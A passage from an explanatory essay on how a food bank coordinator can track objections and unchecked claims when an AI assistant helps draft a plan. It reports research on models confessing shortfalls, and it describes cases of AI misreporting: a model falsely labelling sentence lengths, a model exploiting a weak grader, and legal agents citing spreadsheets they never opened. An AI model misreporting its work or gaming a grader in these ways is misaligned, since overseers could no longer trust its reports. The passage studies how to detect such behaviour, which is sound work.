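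Bronder could also detect an unsupported answer without knowing the right one. A program tried every possible value for the missing entry, and if different values led to different answers, the model needed to look up the entry. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, this rule triggered 21 lookups, which corrected 10 wrong answers and confirmed 11 that had been right by luck. A trustee can reason in the same way. If the insurer's answer decides whether the scheme can go ahead, nobody should write "insurance confirmed" before the insurer has replied.

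The tasks were artificial, and the experiment tested only whether models withdraw answers they should not have given. A version of Gemma 4 looked up the missing value in all 512 of its responses, so it had no such answers to withdraw.

### Training models to admit shortfalls

If training rewards reports that look successful, an assistant may have learned to leave out unfinished work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honest reporting separately. After giving its main answer, the model writes a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

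In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)" anyway. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure appears to include answers in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of failures that the model didn't confess would be higher. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate.

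A confession about the food bank's ledger might reveal that the assistant had marked the insurance as confirmed without evidence. It would be much less likely to reveal an objection the assistant never thought of. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. The company calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a fairly small scale. The coordinator can ask any assistant for a list of shortfalls, but these results don't show how honestly an assistant without the training would answer.

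### When the assistant overclaims in the ledger

An assistant that writes a misleading summary can also write a misleading ledger. It could mark an objection "checked" just because somebody discussed it, or invent a method to fill an empty field. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes legal agents that cited spreadsheets they had never opened. It recommends keeping a list of the sources the agent has opened and having a separate evaluator, rather than the drafter, review the work.

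In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) argue that a record of claims should be kept outside the conversation. If it were kept inside, the agent that makes a claim could also rewrite the record of it, and a summary made when the context fills up could leave out the claims that failed. There would also be no history of who changed a claim's status, when, or on what evidence. Their system accepts a claim into a research paper only if recorded evidence meets conditions set for it in advance. According to Fang and colleagues, Xia and Wang found that the system reduced unsupported claims from about 13.3% to 4.9%. This is encouraging, although Xia and Wang were testing their own system.

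The coordinator can keep the ledger in a shared document with a version history, and let the assistant suggest entries but not close them. Similarly, in *Opera* (2026), a system in which one model criticises a coding agent's work, a criticism stays open until an audit finds a test result or a visible edit that resolves it. For the food bank, somebody other than the coordinator could close the most important entries after seeing the letter or the marked client list. A new chat, or a detector of unfaithful reports, could compare the remaining entries with the transcript, but not with what happened outside the conversation.

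### The effort of keeping a record

Filling in seven fields for 12 objections takes time, and the small charities that would benefit most have little to spare. The assistant can do much of the typing if the coordinator asks for a draft entry as soon as each objection comes up, while the original wording is still at hand. That is easier than reconstructing the entries later from 40 turns of conversation.

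The coordinator can also limit what goes in the record. *Opera* rejects criticisms that only suggest optional tidying or repeat earlier advice without new evidence. The food bank could give a full entry only to objections that might change the trustees' vote, and a single line to the rest. The coordinator may dismiss a serious objection as minor, but the single line at least lets a trustee disagree.

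A short list of what nobody has checked may be enough when the food bank is running a trial with ten clients and can stop it after a fortnight. A full ledger of objections makes more sense before it gives up the lease on its hall.

### When a tidy table reassures too much

Critics of safety cases, a type of assurance case, worry that people will write them to look convincing. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns that an assurance case becomes a "paper exercise" if its writers hide its weaknesses instead of challenging their own assumptions. The food bank's ledger could have the same problem. A coordinator who wants a yes vote might split the fridge check into three successful entries, describe the insurance as "in progress" and leave out whether clients want deliveries at all. The table would look more thorough than the original closing sentence and could create more false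 robustness.

Consistency between a report and its records offers little protection against errors in the records. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific analyses, the agents' claims matched their own reported results in 91.8% of cases where those results were faithful and 91.0% of cases where they were not. A closing report can likewise agree perfectly with a ledger whose entries are wrong.

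The best remedy is to make the weaknesses obvious. The report should begin with the unresolved questions, give no overall score, and name who did not take part in the search for objections. The trustees could pick two "checked" entries and ask to see the evidence. Planting a fault in the plan before a review would also show whether the reviewer whose findings the ledger records can find one. Asking the staff at the queue what would go wrong would be a more direct way to find missing objections than any of these steps.

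A more modest form of assurance argument could help the trustees decide what to do with the remaining doubts. Graydon describes a method by Hawkins and colleagues that keeps the argument for safety separate from the argument for having confidence in it. The writers have to show that they have credible support, that they have identified the gaps, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable, but they do not report a count. At the food bank, the trustees might accept the risk that volunteers will drop out in winter, but not uninsured drivers. The minutes could record both decisions.

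It is less certain that readers would make good use of such a record. The river study, Bronder's experiments and OpenAI's tests measured what models claimed or admitted, not what readers did next. The earlier finding about agents' logs is a reason for caution, because an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving some trustees a plan with the usual closing sentence and others the same plan with a ledger and report. The plan would contain several serious faults, some listed as open and others wrongly marked "checked". The researchers could then record which questions the trustees asked and whether they voted to go ahead.
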